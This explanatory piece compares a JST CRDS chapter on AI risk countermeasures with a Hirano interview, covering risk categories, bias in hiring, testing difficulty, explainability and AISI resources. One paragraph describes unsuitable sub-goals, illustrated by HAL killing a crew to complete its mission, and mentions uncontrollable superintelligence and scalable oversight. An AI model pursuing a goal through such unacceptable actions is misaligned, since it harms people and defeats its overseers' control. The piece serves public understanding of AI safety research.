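JST's Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS) surveys fields of science. Its 40-page chapter on ways to reduce the risks of AI, *AIリスク対策技術* (2026), covers a much wider range of dangers than the Hirano interview, partly because CRDS writes at greater length and in more technical detail.

| Type of risk | Examples from CRDS | Hirano interview |
|---|---|---|
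| Building AI models | Copyright, privacy, use of electricity and water, working conditions | None |
| Malicious use | Fake images and propaganda, advice on making weapons or poisons, fraud, cyberattacks | None |
| Mistaken use | Trust in false answers, emotional dependence, leaks of information, opaque systems | Opacity; companies' overconfidence in hiring software |
| Effects on society | Bias, job losses, harm to education, justice and democracy | Bias in hiring |
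| Unexpected or uncontrollable behaviour | Unsuitable sub-goals, superintelligence | Robot weapons, HAL 9000, a brief mention of AI that surpasses people |

Science Portal has covered fake videos elsewhere, in its feature on the G7 principles. The larger gap is in the last row. An unsuitable sub-goal is a step towards a system's assigned goal that people would never accept, such as HAL killing the crew to complete the mission. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people.

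CRDS includes two related research areas among its keywords. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than the people checking them. The Hirano interview describes the kind of danger this research addresses but mentions neither field, so readers might think law and caution are the only responses available.

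CRDS also explains why AI is hard to make predictable. Engineers can usually test ordinary software piece by piece and then as a whole. With machine learning, adding a single example to the training data can affect the entire system, so testing the parts separately guarantees much less.

The centre's account of bias supports Hirano's worries about hiring. Removing gender from the data may not prevent discrimination, because other details can be closely related to gender. A six-month gap in a woman's career, one of Hirano's examples, could be such a detail.

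CRDS describes tools that explain opaque systems by imitating them with simpler ones or by identifying which facts most influenced a result. These explanations are approximate, and a company could use them to make an unfair system look fair. An explanation alone might therefore not have satisfied the teachers in Houston, who needed a way to check their scores.

CRDS bases how carefully developers must check a system on how serious its mistakes are, how much of the decision it makes, and how hard its surroundings are to control. This is more precise than Hirano's contrast between mechanical decisions and value judgments, since a self-driving car makes mostly mechanical decisions but its mistakes can kill people.

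The chapter also points readers to practical help from AISI, which published a guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024 and a free testing tool a year later. Neither part of the Hirano interview mentions the institute.
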